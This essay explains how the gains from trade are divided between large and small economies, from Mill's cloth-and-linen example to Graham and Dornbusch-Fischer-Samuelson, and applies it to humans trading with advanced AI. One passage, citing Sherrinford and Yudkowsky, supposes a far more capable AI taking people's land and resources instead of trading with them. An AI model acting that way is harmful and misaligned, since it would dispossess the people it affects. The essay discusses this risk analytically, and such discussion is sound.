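# Why the smaller economy captures most gains from trade, applied to humans and AI

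## Comparative advantage and the division of the gains

The theory of comparative advantage explains why two economies can both gain by trading, even when one of them is better at producing everything. A less familiar result is that, in the simplest models, nearly all of the gain goes to the smaller partner when the other is much larger. Economists developed this result for nations, but some now describe advanced AI as resembling a very large foreign economy. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models a world in which AI systems can do all economically valuable work, and describes people there as trading with "a country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase taken from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Humanity would be the small country in that picture, which raises the question of whether being small would be an advantage if AI came to produce far more than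 humans do.

Most of the theory needed for an answer is about two hundred years old and starts from opportunity cost, which is the amount of one good an economy must give up to make one more unit of another. A farmer who sows a spare field with wheat, for example, gives up the barley it could have grown. An economy that does not trade is in autarky. Inside it, two goods exchange at roughly their opportunity cost, since a buyer who faced a higher price could make the good instead. This rate of exchange is the autarky price, and two economies have a reason to trade when their autarky prices differ.

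### Cloth and linen

In the 1844 essay *Of the Laws of Interchange between Nations*, the English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill worked out how two countries share the gains from trade, using figures he invented to be easy to follow. In his example, 10 yards of cloth take as much labour to make as 15 yards of linen in England, and as much as 20 yards in Germany.

To make 10 yards of cloth, England gives up 15 yards of linen and Germany gives up 20. England therefore has a comparative advantage in cloth, meaning a lower opportunity cost of making it. For each yard of linen, England gives up two-thirds of a yard of cloth and Germany gives up half a yard, so Germany has the comparative advantage in linen. With two goods and two countries, each country always has a comparative advantage in a different good, unless their opportunity costs are identical, in which case neither has a motive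 to trade.

The gain comes from moving labour between industries. Suppose England shifts some workers from linen to cloth, making 15 fewer yards of linen and 10 more yards of cloth, while Germany does the reverse, making 10 fewer yards of cloth and 20 more yards of linen. Together they have as much cloth as before and 5 more yards of linen, though nobody has worked longer or invented anything. Those 5 yards are the entire gain on each 10 yards of cloth that England sends to Germany.

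How the gains are divided depends on the rate of exchange. Transport costs aside, once trade opens, cloth and linen must exchange at the same rate in both countries, say *r* yards of linen for 10 yards of cloth. England receives *r* yards of linen for labour that would have made 15 at home, so it gains *r* − 15. Germany gives *r* yards of linen for cloth that would have taken the labour needed to make 20, so it gains 20 − *r*. The two gains add up to 5 whatever *r* is.

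| Yards of linen for 10 yards of cloth | England's gain (yards of linen) | Germany's gain (yards of linen) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 5 |
| 16 | 1 | 4 |
| 18 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 | 5 | 0 |

Mill also worked through a rate of 18 yards of linen for 10 yards of cloth. At that rate, England gets 3 more yards of linen than the same labour would have produced at home, a gain of a fifth. Germany gives up 18 yards of linen for its cloth instead of 20, a saving of a tenth. At a rate of 20, England gains a third, but Germany gains nothing because it gives up as much linen for English cloth as it would to make its own. At a rate of 15, Germany saves 5 yards of linen, and England gets no more linen than it could have made itself.

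The trading rate has to fall within those two figures, which are the countries' autarky prices. If 10 yards of cloth bought only 14 yards of linen, England would do better to make its own linen instead of trading, and if they cost 21, Germany would make its own cloth. Neither side is worse off at any rate between the limits, though at either limit one side gains nothing.

An economy's terms of trade are the quantity of imports it gets for one unit of its exports. England's terms of trade are best, and its gains largest, when the rate equals Germany's autarky price. England gains nothing at its own autarky price, because it could already exchange the goods at that rate at home. Likewise, Germany gains the most at England's autarky price and nothing at its own. The rate depends on how much each country wants the other's goods and on the size of each economy.

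Mill wrote the essay partly to correct an error by David Ricardo, the economist who had set out the principle in 1817. Ricardo had explained where the gain comes from but had written as if each country gained the whole difference in costs. Mill, who thought this a mere oversight, pointed out that the two countries share a single difference, so if England takes all 5 yards, Germany gets none.

### When one side is better at everything

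Only the ratios matter in Mill's example, not whether an English worker is faster or slower than a German one. Ricardo had made the point more starkly in his chapter *On Foreign Trade*. He supposed that England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth and 120 to make a certain quantity of wine, while Portugal needs 90 for the cloth and only 80 for the wine. Portugal is better at both, but it still gains by making wine and importing cloth. If the two quantities exchange one for one, Portugal uses the labour of 80 men to get cloth that would have taken 90 to make, which saves the work of 10. England uses the labour of 100 men to get wine that would have taken 120, which saves the work of 20.

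So the less productive side can trade, and can even make the larger saving, but its workers do not necessarily become as well off as those on the other side. Anderson's *International Trade Theory*, a survey for an economics dictionary, illustrates this with wages. At home a bushel of wheat takes 2 hours of labour and a pound of cheese takes 3. Abroad they take 4 and 8. The foreign country exports wheat, the good in which it lags least, and Anderson shows that once trade opens, the foreign wage must lie between three-eighths and one-half of the home wage.

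At the top of that range, the foreign country captures the entire gain. A pound of cheese then trades for 1.5 bushels of wheat, which is the home country's autarky price. An hour of foreign work buys a sixth of a pound of cheese, a third more than the eighth of a pound it would make without trade. But an hour of home work still makes a third of a pound, twice what the foreign hour buys. The foreign country remains poorer even with all the gains from trade, because its workers are less productive and trade does not change that.

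### Whether, how much, and for whom

Arguments about comparative advantage often conflate whether trade yields a gain, how the gain is divided, and how large it is. Trade yields a gain if and only if the two sides' autarky prices, the relative prices each would have without trade, differ. The division depends on where the trading rate falls between those prices. The size depends on how far apart the prices are and how much the two sides trade.

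A country can gain more from a trade in which it captures a smaller share of the gains. If Mill's German figure were 16 instead of 20, there would be one yard of linen to share, and England would be about 7 per cent better off in linen for each yard of cloth it exports if it captured all of it. If the German figure were 150, there would be 135 yards to share, and England would be 90 per cent better off with only a tenth of them.

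Mill concluded in *The Principles of Political Economy* that the richest countries, other things equal, gain the least from a given amount of foreign trade, because their greater demand for foreign goods turns the terms of trade against them. But he added that their total gains are generally larger than those of poorer countries, because they trade so much more.

Much writing on AI and jobs considers only whether there is a gain from trade. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* (May 2026) is more careful. It makes the usual argument that humans will keep work in which their time costs less than the computing power an AI would need, but concedes that the principle of comparative advantage implies nothing about how the benefits are distributed. This is nearly right, though the principle does set limits, since neither partner will accept a rate worse than its own autarky price. It doesn't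 determine where the rate falls within those limits, so a claim that humans would receive nearly all the gains from trade with AI needs a further argument about what sets the rate. Even if that argument succeeds, humans could still gain little, because the total gain may be small.

### The option to refuse

Wherever the rate settles, an offer of trade cannot leave a partner worse off if that partner is free to turn it down. An economy facing new outside prices can still produce everything it produced in autarky. If it instead produces whatever sells for the most at those prices, the proceeds must be at least enough to buy its old basket of goods, usually with something left over. Samuelson (1939), in *The Gains from International Trade*, argued that some trade is better than none even without Ricardo's assumption that labour determines value, and that this result follows from much more general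 theories of how markets reach equilibrium.

Restrepo gives a version of this guarantee for AI. If a small group of workers withdrew into a "no-AGI zone" and produced as people did before AI, then under constant returns it would make as much per head as before. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all the work people do.) A competitive economy already arranges production so that no reshuffling can raise total output. The group therefore cannot make more inside the zone than it contributes outside, and its wages equal that contribution. So total wages in the AI economy must be at least as high as they were before AI.

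The guarantee applies to each partner as a whole. Anderson stresses that trade usually leaves some people in each country worse off, typically those tied to industries that compete with imports, and that the winners rarely compensate them in full. Restrepo's result is also about total wages, so many individual wages could still fall.

The smaller economy also needs a real option to refuse. In *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, the pseudonymous Sherrinford (2024) notes that when Ricardo's theory says trade leaves neither side worse off, it means compared to being on its own. This presupposes that each side can choose to be left alone and owns itself and its product. Sherrinford imagines a dictator of England who conquers Portugal. The dictator would still do well to put each country's workers where their comparative advantage lies, and output would still rise, but the dictator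 would decide whether the Portuguese got any of the gain. Similarly, horses never traded with their owners, and comparative advantage did not protect them when cars replaced them.

Comparative advantage also doesn't imply that trade is the stronger side's most profitable option, because it compares trading with being left alone, not with taking what the other side has. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 essay on the dangers of AI far more capable than people, Yudkowsky observes that Ricardo's law never implied that Europeans would profit most by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land, since the land could be worth more to the Europeans than anything its inhabitants had to sell.

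People also need resources to refuse trade, even if they are allowed to refuse it. Those in Restrepo's no-AGI zone would need land, energy and materials, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument no longer holds if these are scarce and the zone has to compete with the AI economy for them.

### What the model assumes

Mill's arithmetic works because the example leaves a good deal out. Two of the omissions, that there are only two countries and only two goods, are there to keep the sums short, and Mill thought that adding more of either would alter the numbers without altering the principle. Four other conditions do more of the work:

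- Costs are constant. Deardorff, a trade economist, states this as a fixed amount of labour for each unit of a good, however much of it a country makes. Germany's 20 yards stay 20 yards whether it weaves a little linen or a great deal.
- Sellers compete, so that goods sell at what they cost to make. No single English merchant controls enough of the cloth to hold some back and push up the rate.
- Exchange is free of cost. Saylor Academy's *Ricardian Model Assumptions*, part of an open textbook, lists costless transport between countries, and the same has to go for the effort of finding a partner, agreeing terms and checking the goods. Otherwise some of the 5 yards disappear before anyone can share them.
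- Resources stay on their own side. Workers can move from linen to cloth inside England, but English labour and capital do not move to Germany, and German producers do not bid for English land.

Ricardo acknowledged that his argument depended heavily on capital and labour staying in their own countries. He thought owners of capital mostly keep it at home because they fear losing it once it is out of their immediate control, and because people dislike leaving the country of their birth to live under unfamiliar laws and government. If capital and labour moved freely to wherever they were most productive, Portugal would make both the wine and the cloth, and England would not specialise in cloth.

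## How the larger partner's costs set the price

Under these conditions, costs keep the rate of exchange between 15 and 20 yards of linen for 10 yards of cloth, and demand determines where in that range it settles. If one country is too small to supply everything the other wants, demand pushes the rate to the limit set by the larger country's own costs.

### Reciprocal demand

Mill began with an arbitrary rate of exchange and asked whether it could last. Suppose 10 yards of cloth exchange for 17 yards of linen, and Germans want 10,000 yards of cloth at that rate, for which they must give 17,000 yards of linen. If the English want exactly that much linen, trade balances and nobody has a reason to offer different terms.

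Now suppose the English want only 13,600 yards of linen at the rate of 17 yards of linen for 10 of cloth. They pay with 8,000 yards of cloth, but the Germans want 10,000. German buyers compete for the cloth by offering more linen, say 18 yards for 10. Linen is now cheaper for the English, so they buy 16,200 yards, and cloth is more expensive for the Germans, so they buy only 9,000. Trade balances again, because 9,000 yards of cloth exchange for 16,200 yards of linen at the new rate. If the English had wanted more than 17,000 yards of linen at the original rate, they would have competed for it by offering more cloth, and the rate would have fallen below 17.

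Under reciprocal demand, the rate at which two countries exchange goods moves until each country's exports and imports are equal in value. A country gets good terms when foreign demand for its exports is high and its own demand for imports is low. As Mill put it, "The market is cheapest to those whose demand is small."

The 1844 essay includes an extreme case in which one country takes the entire gain because its demand is fixed. Suppose Germans want exactly 10,000 yards of cloth, whatever the price. At 20 yards of linen for 10 of cloth, England would earn 20,000 yards of linen, less than the English want. They offer their cloth on better terms, but the Germans buy no more of it, so England earns even less linen. The rate keeps falling until linen is so expensive that the English want only as much as 10,000 yards of cloth will buy. That may not happen until the rate reaches 15 yards of linen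 for 10 of cloth, England's autarky price.

Germany would then get practically the whole gain. Mill thought England would keep a very small part of it, because German sellers would have to price their linen slightly below what it cost to make in England to keep English producers out of the market. This result does not depend on which country is larger. Bastable (1887), in *The Theory of International Values*, judged it likely whenever one side wants a limited amount and the other wants a great deal. Mill did not expect such extremes in general, but he expected the division of the gains to be "much oftener, on the whole, unequal than equal".

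William Thornton, a friend of Mill's, and other critics persuaded him that reciprocal demand might balance trade at more than one rate. At 18 yards of linen for 10 of cloth, for instance, the English might buy 17,500 yards of linen with 9,722 yards of cloth, and the Germans might want exactly 9,722 yards because cloth was more expensive. Trade would then balance at 18 as well as at 17. In the third edition of the *Principles*, Mill responded by assuming that people spend a fixed amount on each good whatever its price. That assumption leaves only one possible rate, so the effect of a country's size can be worked out.

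### A partner that grows

This example uses Mill's costs and gives each country a size. England can make 1,000 yards of cloth, 1,500 yards of linen, or a mixture. Germany can make *N* yards of linen, *N*/2 yards of cloth, or a mixture. People in both countries spend half their income on each good. Without trade, England consumes 500 yards of cloth and 750 of linen, while Germany consumes *N*/4 yards of cloth and *N*/2 of linen.

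If both countries specialise, they produce 1,000 yards of cloth and *N* yards of linen in total. Half of all spending goes on each good, so all the cloth is worth as much as all the linen. A yard of cloth therefore sells for *N*/1,000 yards of linen, provided this lies between the autarky prices of 1.5 and 2.

| Linen Germany could make (*N*) | Linen paid for a yard of cloth | Linen England consumes (750 without trade) | Cloth Germany consumes | Cloth Germany would consume without trade |
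|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1.6 | 800 | 500 | 400 |
| 1,750 | 1.75 | 875 | 500 | 437.5 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Trade doesn't change how much cloth England consumes or how much linen Germany consumes, so the table shows all the gains. As Germany grows from 1,600 to 2,000, England's gain rises from 50 yards of linen to 250, and Germany's gain falls from 100 yards of cloth to nothing. Germany has more linen to offer for the same 1,000 yards of English cloth, so its buyers bid up the price of cloth.

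At *N* = 20,000, the formula for two specialised countries would give a price of 20 yards of linen for a yard of cloth. No German would accept that price, because the labour that makes 2 yards of linen could make a yard of cloth at home. At a price of 2 yards, Germans are as willing to make cloth as to buy it, so the price can't rise above 2 yards.

The price of cloth cannot stay below 2 either. At 1.9, for example, every German producer would gain by making linen and buying English cloth. Germans would want more than 5,000 yards of cloth, but England has only 500 to sell after meeting its own needs, so German buyers would bid the price back up to 2.

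England sells Germany 500 yards of cloth for 1,000 yards of linen. Germany wants 5,000 yards of cloth, so it makes the other 4,500 itself. It also makes 11,000 yards of linen, sends 1,000 to England and keeps 10,000. The Germans end up with the same 5,000 yards of cloth and 10,000 yards of linen they had before, while the English have a third more linen.

This is price pinning, in which the larger partner's autarky price becomes the trading price because that partner still makes both goods. England is now a small economy in the economist's sense, meaning it buys and sells too little to move the price at which it trades. If England doubled its cloth exports, Germany would make 500 fewer yards for itself and the price would still be 2.

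The textbook chapter *Technology and International Income Distribution*, by Caves, Frankel and Jones, shows why the price behaves this way with a world supply curve that has two steps. In its cloth example, England supplies the first 1,000 yards at a price of 1.5. Supply stays at 1,000 yards at any price between 1.5 and 2, because England has no labour left and German producers earn more from linen. At 2, Germany will make as much cloth as people want. If demand is exactly 1,000 yards, the price can be anywhere from 1.5 to 2, but if people want more, it has to be 2. The textbook also gives the example of tomato trade between Mexico and the United States. Mexico could never supply the whole American market, so if these were the only two countries, American growers would have to supply some of the tomatoes and the price would have to reflect their costs.

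### Why the larger side trades for no gain

Edgeworth (1894), in *Theory of International Values*, argued that Germany trades even though it ends up exactly where it started because individual producers make the decision, not the country as a whole. Suppose there is no trade and Germans make all their own cloth. A German producer who switches to linen gives up 1 yard of cloth and gets 2 yards of linen. The producer may be able to buy a yard of English cloth for 1.6 yards of linen and keep the other 0.4 as profit. Other producers do the same, and their competition for English cloth raises its price until the profit is gone. By then England is exporting all the cloth it can spare.

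The absence of trade is therefore unstable, even though the large country as a whole gains nothing by ending it. The first German producers to trade do gain, but competition among them passes the benefit to the English. Edgeworth's answer depends on there being many separate German producers, each free to undercut the others.

### What moves the price once Germany's costs set it

Deardorff (2007), in *The Ricardian Model*, points out that a change in tastes does not affect the price while one country makes both goods. If people everywhere began spending 60 per cent of their income on cloth, Germany would move labour from linen to cloth and the price would stay at 2. If each country made only one good, the same change would raise the price and improve England's terms of trade.

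Each increase in German output from *N* = 1,600 to *N* = 2,000 raises England's gain. At *N* = 2,000 the gain reaches 250 yards of linen, and England has the best rate that German costs allow. Further growth in Germany, whether to 20,000 or 2 million, doesn't raise the gain as long as the German cost of cloth in linen stays the same.

Mill asked who benefits when a German invention lets the labour that made 20 yards of linen make 30. In his original example, where both countries specialise, the answer depends on how much more linen the English buy as it gets cheaper. But if Germany makes both goods, demand doesn't affect the answer, and England's terms of trade improve by the full change in Germany's cost ratio. Germany can now make 30,000 yards of linen or 10,000 of cloth, so a yard of cloth costs it 3 yards of linen, and England can sell its 500 yards of cloth for 1,500 yards of linen instead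 of 1,000.

If the invention helps German cloth-makers instead, England gains less from trade. Suppose Germany can still make 20,000 yards of linen, but now 12,500 of cloth instead of 10,000. It then gives up only 1.6 yards of linen for each yard of cloth, and England's gain shrinks from 250 yards of linen to 50. If Germany could make about 13,300 yards of cloth, it would give up as much linen per yard of cloth as England does, and there would be no gain from trade. An invention that raised German output of both goods by half would not change England's gain. The small economy's gain depends on how productive its partner is in one good relative to the other.

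### How large is large enough

In the table, England captures all the gains from trade if Germany is at least as large as England. Equal size is enough because people spend half their income on cloth, and the size required generally depends on that share.

Let *b* be the share of spending, in both countries, that goes on the small side's export. Measure both incomes at the large side's autarky prices, and call them *S* for the small economy and *L* for the large one. At those prices, people in the two countries together want to spend *b*(*S* + *L*) on the small side's export. The small economy can supply at most *S* worth of it, and only by making nothing else. The large economy must therefore make some of the good itself if

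*b*(*S* + *L*) > *S*, which rearranges to *L*/*S* > (1 − *b*)/*b*.

In the example, England can make 1,000 yards of cloth, each worth 2 yards of linen at German prices, so its income is 2,000 yards of linen. With *b* at 50 per cent, the right-hand side is 1, and Germany's costs set the price once *N* passes 2,000. When *N* is exactly 2,000, England can just meet the whole demand for cloth, and the price is already 2.

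The less a partner spends on a small economy's export, the larger that partner must be before the small economy can be sure of the best price. Germany must be more than 9 times as large as England if cloth takes 10 per cent of spending, and more than 99 times as large, with an *N* above 198,000, if cloth takes 1 per cent.

Below that size, the small economy may get nothing. Take *b* at 1 per cent and *N* at 20,000, so that Germany is ten times as large as England. At a price of 2, the two countries' total demand for cloth is 110 yards, but England could make 1,000. English sellers undercut one another until the price falls to 1.5, England's autarky price. England makes all the cloth for both countries and uses the rest of its labour for linen. It consumes exactly what it would have consumed without trade. Germany gets 133 yards of cloth for the linen it would have given up to make 100 yards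 itself, so the larger country captures the entire gain.

The smaller country's costs can also set the price. If cloth takes 90 per cent of spending, Germany's costs set the price once Germany is more than a ninth of England's size. England can then be several times larger than Germany and still take the whole gain. Deardorff calls the country that goes on making both goods the larger one, but adds in passing that it need not be. It does have to be large relative to the supply of the good it imports.

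With these costs, the range of sizes in which both countries gain is narrow. The upper price limit is a third higher than the lower one, so Germany has to grow by only a third to move the price from one to the other, whatever *b* is. With *b* at 50 per cent, that means growing from 1,500 to 2,000, and with *b* at 1 per cent, from 148,500 to 198,000. Outside that range one country gets all the gains, which the economist Frank Graham considered the normal result when there are only two countries and two goods.

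A bigger gap in costs widens the band of possible prices and increases the total gain from trade, but the small economy then needs a larger partner to capture all of that gain. Suppose each yard of cloth cost Germany 15 yards of linen to make instead of 2. At that price, England's 1,000 yards of cloth would be worth 15,000 yards of linen, and with *b* at 50 per cent, Germany would need to make more than 15,000 yards of linen before its costs set the price. If it could, England would consume 7,500 yards of linen instead of the 750 it consumes without trade. If Germany could make only 2,000 yards, the price would still be 2, as in the table. England would get its 250 extra yards of linen, while Germans would pay 2 yards of linen for each yard of cloth that would have cost them 15 to make.

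Size here means total income, so the condition is the same whether Germany has many workers or a few very productive ones. Mill made a related point about the smaller country. If England and France both sell Germany 10 yards of cloth for 17 yards of linen, and French weavers need twice as much labour as English ones to make the cloth, the French get the same amount of linen per yard of cloth but work twice as long for it. The efficiency of a country's labour affects how long its people work for its imports, but not the rate at which its goods exchange.

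### Rich countries and Mill's objection

The table supports Mill's view that the richest countries gain the least from a given amount of trade. Germany saves 0.4 yards of linen per yard of imported cloth when *N* is 1,600, but only 0.25 at 1,750 and nothing at 2,000.

Mill's other claim, that rich countries still gain more in total, does not fit this example. When Germany's own costs set the price, imported cloth is no cheaper than cloth made at home, so Germany gains nothing however much it trades. Mill can be right about the total only if rich countries usually trade at rates between the limits.

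Mill believed that they did, and gave his reason in a note to the same chapter. He had changed the figures for this discussion, so that a yard of cloth cost one yard of linen in England and two in Germany. England can spare the labour to make a million yards of cloth for export, and Germany wants 1.2 million. Mill wrote that, at first sight, Germany would make the remaining 200,000 yards itself, the cost of making them would set the price of all the cloth (price pinning), and England would take the whole gain.

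Mill then argued that this situation would not last. Germans still want 200,000 yards of cloth that England could profitably sell them. Germany must also have some advantage over England in other goods, though a smaller one than in linen. England would start importing those goods too, and the workers who used to make them would make cloth instead. If they made only 200,000 more yards, England would still sell everything at the German price. If they made more, England would have to lower the price to sell the surplus, and Germany would get a share of the gain.

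Edgeworth thought the first answer was correct. Mill's original problem allowed England a million yards of cloth for export, and Mill avoided this result only by letting England make more. Viner's *Studies in the Theory of International Trade* (1937) traces the first answer through several other writers. William Whewell had already used Mill's illustrations to show that one country might well gain nothing and specialise only in part. The economist J. S. Nicholson later argued that with two countries of unequal size and two goods, the smaller would probably get all or nearly all of the gain, and that Mill had caused some confusion by leaving size out.

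Mill's note and Edgeworth's reply are compatible because they apply to different cases. With two goods, England runs out of labour and the German price holds. With more goods, England may be able to free labour for cloth by importing things it used to make. Whether that moves the price depends on how much cloth the freed labour can make, compared with how much Germany still makes for itself. In Mill's figures, the gap is 200,000 yards against exports of a million, so a modest shift of workers could close it. In the example with *N* at 20,000, Germany makes 4,500 yards of cloth for itself, but England could make at most 1,000 even if it made nothing else.

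## Many goods, and what small economies have gained

In his note to the *Principles*, Mill raised the possibility that additional goods would stop a small economy from taking the whole gain, and Frank Graham built a general theory on it. Graham (1923), in *The Theory of International Values Re-examined*, argued that Mill had mistaken an exceptional case for the normal one, and he went further in a 1932 article also called *The Theory of International Values*. In his view, goods produced in several countries fix the terms of trade, national demand has almost no lasting effect on those terms, and small countries have no special advantage.

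### A third good

Adding paper to Mill's example of cloth and linen shows the effect of an extra good. Suppose an hour of English labour makes as much cloth as four hours of German labour, as much paper as two, and as much linen as one. Suppose also that people in both countries spend a third of their income on each good.

The English wage must then lie between one and four times the German wage. If it were more than four times as high, Germany could make even cloth more cheaply. England would undersell Germany in everything if its wage were below Germany's. If Germany has twice as many workers as England, the English wage settles at twice the German wage. At that wage, paper costs the same to make in either country, so both make it. England puts two-thirds of its workers into cloth and the rest into paper, while Germany makes the remaining paper and all the linen.

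An hour of English cloth-making now buys linen that takes a German two hours to make, twice as much as the English hour would have produced at home. Germans get cloth for two hours of work instead of four. Both countries gain because the cost of paper keeps the price of cloth midway between what it would be in each country without trade. If there were no paper and people spent that third of their income on linen instead, England, given the sizes of the two countries, would supply so much cloth that its price would fall to the English price without trade, and Germany would get the entire gain.

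| German workers per English worker | English wage (German wage = 1) | What England makes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 2 | All the cloth and some or all of the paper |
| 4 to 8 | Rises from 2 to 4 | All the cloth and nothing else |
| More than 8 | 4 | Some of the cloth |

England captures the whole gain only in the last row, where Germany also makes cloth, so price pinning applies to England's only export. With one to four German workers per English worker, England makes both paper and cloth, and its weaker advantage in paper holds its wage at twice the German one. Between four and eight, England makes only cloth, but cloth still sells for less than it would cost Germans to make, so they keep part of the gain. Graham likewise argued that a country can reach its best possible terms of trade only when it exports a single good, and that a long list of exports is usually a sign that its terms have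 already worsened.

### Linked competition

Graham called the effect of the paper "linked competition," a phrase he credited to a former student, C. R. Whittlesey. Two countries that make the same good must sell it at the same price, which ties their wages together. Those wages then determine the prices of everything else the two countries make, including goods only one of them produces.

The tie can run through a third country. Graham's example was trade between India and Britain, which economists had tried to explain by the strength of each country's demand for the other's goods. Indian farmers grew tea but could also grow cotton and wheat, and they would switch crops until each paid equally well. Indian cotton and wheat competed with America's, American farm workers could move into textiles and steel, and American textiles and steel competed with Britain's. Indian tea therefore had a definite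 long-run price in British steel, even though neither country made the other's product.

Changes in demand therefore have little effect on prices. If people in the three-good example began spending 40 per cent of their income on cloth and 30 per cent on each of the others, England would move workers out of paper until four-fifths of its workforce made cloth. Germany would make more of the paper, and no price would change. Graham complained that Mill and his followers treated each country's list of exports as fixed, when the list changes as soon as prices move. With more goods and countries, a smaller price movement is enough to bring in a new producer. Graham worked through cases with as many as ten countries and ten goods and found that the possible range of long-run terms of trade became very small.

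Goods of this kind are common today. Sato (2017), in *Graham-type Trade Model under the Condition of Full Employment*, lists cars from Japan, the United States and Germany; electronics from Japan, Korea and China; and beef from Brazil, Australia and the United States. Small changes in demand alter how much each linked country produces. Sato applies Mill's account, in which prices adjust, only to countries with no such link.

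Linked competition also affects who benefits from an invention. *Graham's Theory of International Values Revisited* (2021) reconstructs the theory and finds that a country's relative wage rises when it becomes more productive in a good that other countries also make, but not in a good that only it makes. In the three-good example, suppose English cloth-makers double their output per hour while Germany has two workers for each English one. Because both countries still make paper, the English wage stays at twice the German wage. The price of cloth falls by half, and German buyers benefit as much per yard as English ones.

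These are long-run results, and Graham accepted that demand could matter a great deal before producers had time to change what they made. His example was Cuba, which depended on sugar. The New York price of its raw sugar fell from 20 cents a pound to less than 1 cent in little more than a decade, and the country went from prosperity to destitution. A small economy gets its best terms by exporting few goods, but this also leaves it exposed when their prices fall.

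### Von Mering's reply

In the 1923 article, Graham made up examples of trade between countries of various sizes, found that the small ones did not always do better, and concluded that their supposed tendency to gain more had no scientific basis. The economist Otto von Mering replied in 1931 that arbitrary examples could show only that small countries do not *necessarily* gain more. Testing whether size has an effect requires changing the size of one country and holding everything else constant. Von Mering did this with Graham's own method and found the tendency. The table above shows it too, since the English wage never falls as Germany grows and eventually doubles.

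Von Mering also found that as a country's output grows, it passes through ranges in which prices move and demand has some influence. With three goods, such a range is wide, from four German workers per English worker to eight. Graham replied that with many goods, such ranges would be narrow and unusual.

On size, Graham conceded that von Mering was right to object to his method and partly right on the substance. He imagined a country that annexes its neighbours until it contains almost the whole world. Its internal prices would then be nearly the same as the prices at which it traded with the last independent state, so it would gain almost nothing from that trade. He concluded that a country's share of the gains from international trade must vary inversely with its size.

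But Graham thought this true only as a matter of bookkeeping. Annexation turns foreign trade into domestic trade without changing what anyone consumes. He proposed the opposite test, in which a country splits in two and each half keeps producing what it did before. Neither half would trade on better terms than the undivided country had. He objected that von Mering, in enlarging a country, had also increased the world supply of whatever it exported, which lowers the price no matter who produces it. Graham concluded that the tendency for small countries to secure the larger real gains was "non-existent".

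Graham is right that drawing a border around a group of people does not improve their terms of trade. They benefit when the things they are best at making are scarce relative to what everyone else wants to buy. That scarcity does depend on size when a partner grows by producing more, which is the change von Mering examined. An AI sector that expanded by adding chips and energy would grow in this way, because it would add to world output.

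Graham's other qualification holds in both versions. He noted that a small country whose costs happened to match world prices would gain little from trade, while a country as large as Germany or Russia could gain a great deal by exchanging manufactures for food and raw materials.

### A ranked list of goods

With three goods, the English wage moves in steps. *Comparative Advantage, Trade, and Payments in a Ricardian Model with a Continuum* (Dornbusch, Fischer and Samuelson, 1977) removes the steps by assuming so many goods that they form an unbroken list. The list runs from the good in which the home country has the greatest comparative advantage to the one in which it has the least. The home country makes every good above a cut-off point, and the foreign country makes the rest.

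Two conditions together determine the cut-off and the relative wage. First, each good goes to the country that can make it more cheaply at current wages, so a higher home wage means the home country makes fewer kinds of goods. Second, the home country's total income must equal what the whole world spends on its goods. Only one combination of relative wage and cut-off satisfies both conditions.

To see what size does, let England be the home country, and let people everywhere spend the same amount on each good. Number the positions on the list from 0 to 1. At position *z*, an hour of English labour does the work of 4^(1 − 2*z*) German hours, which is four at the top of the list, one in the middle and a quarter at the bottom. If England makes the goods from 0 to *z*, and Germany has *R* times as many workers, the English wage *w*, measured in German wages, has to satisfy

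*w* = 4^(1 − 2*z*) and *w* = *R* × *z*/(1 − *z*).

When the countries are the same size, the solution is *z* = 1/2 and *w* = 1, so each country makes half the goods and wages are equal. If Germany then grows to six times England's size, world spending on English goods at the old wages would far exceed what English workers could supply, so the English wage rises. As it rises, the goods in which England had only a slight advantage become cheaper to make in Germany. The process stops at *z* = 1/4, where both conditions give an English wage twice the German one.

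| German workers per English worker | Share of goods England makes | English wage (German wage = 1) | Rise in English real income over autarky | Rise in German real income over autarky | England's share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 41% | 41% | 50% |
| 6 | 25% | 2 | 118% | 9% | 69% |
| 100 | 3.5% | 3.6 | 264% | 0.2% | 94% |

In the last column, a country's gain is the income it could give up, at the prices under trade, and still be as well off as in autarky. England's share of the total gain grows from half to 94 per cent. It never reaches 100 because, however large Germany becomes, England alone still makes a few goods at the top of the list, and Germans buy them for slightly less than they would cost to make at home. In the two-good case England's gain stopped growing once German costs set the price, but here it keeps rising, ever more slowly, towards a limit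 at which English workers earn four times the German wage.

The same forces operate with any list of goods on which the home country's advantage declines steadily. Dornbusch and colleagues showed that growth abroad always raises the home country's real income and relative wage, and lowers real income per head abroad as long as people spend fixed shares of their income on each good. The home country's share of world income still falls. England's share of the two countries' income drops from half in the first row to a quarter in the second, even though each English worker is better off.

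A partner can also grow by becoming more productive. If German workers became six times as productive at everything while the two workforces stayed equal in size, English real income would rise from 41 to 118 per cent above autarky, exactly as it does when the German workforce grows sixfold. But the English wage would fall from parity with the German wage to a third of it. Relative pay and the gain from trade can therefore move in opposite directions. This result depends on the pattern of costs not changing.

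### What spending at home reveals

Applying the ranked list to real countries would require knowing what each would have to pay to make the goods it now imports, and nobody observes those costs. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, found a way around the problem. In a broad class of trade models, two figures are enough to calculate a country's gain from trade. One is λ, the share of its spending that goes on its own goods. The other is the trade elasticity ε, which measures how sharply imports fall relative to domestic purchases when the cost of trading rises. At an elasticity of 5, a 1 per cent rise in that cost reduces imports by about 5 per cent relative to purchases of home goods. With ε written as a positive number, the formula is

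gain = 1 − λ^(1/ε),

where the gain is the proportion of real income the country would lose if it stopped trading.

We can infer the prices people face from what they buy. In autarky a country spends everything at home, so λ is 1. When foreign goods become cheaper, some spending moves abroad. A given volume of imports implies only a modest gain if buyers switch readily between foreign and domestic goods, because a small saving then moves a lot of spending. If they switch reluctantly, the same volume implies that the imports are worth much more to them than the domestic alternatives.

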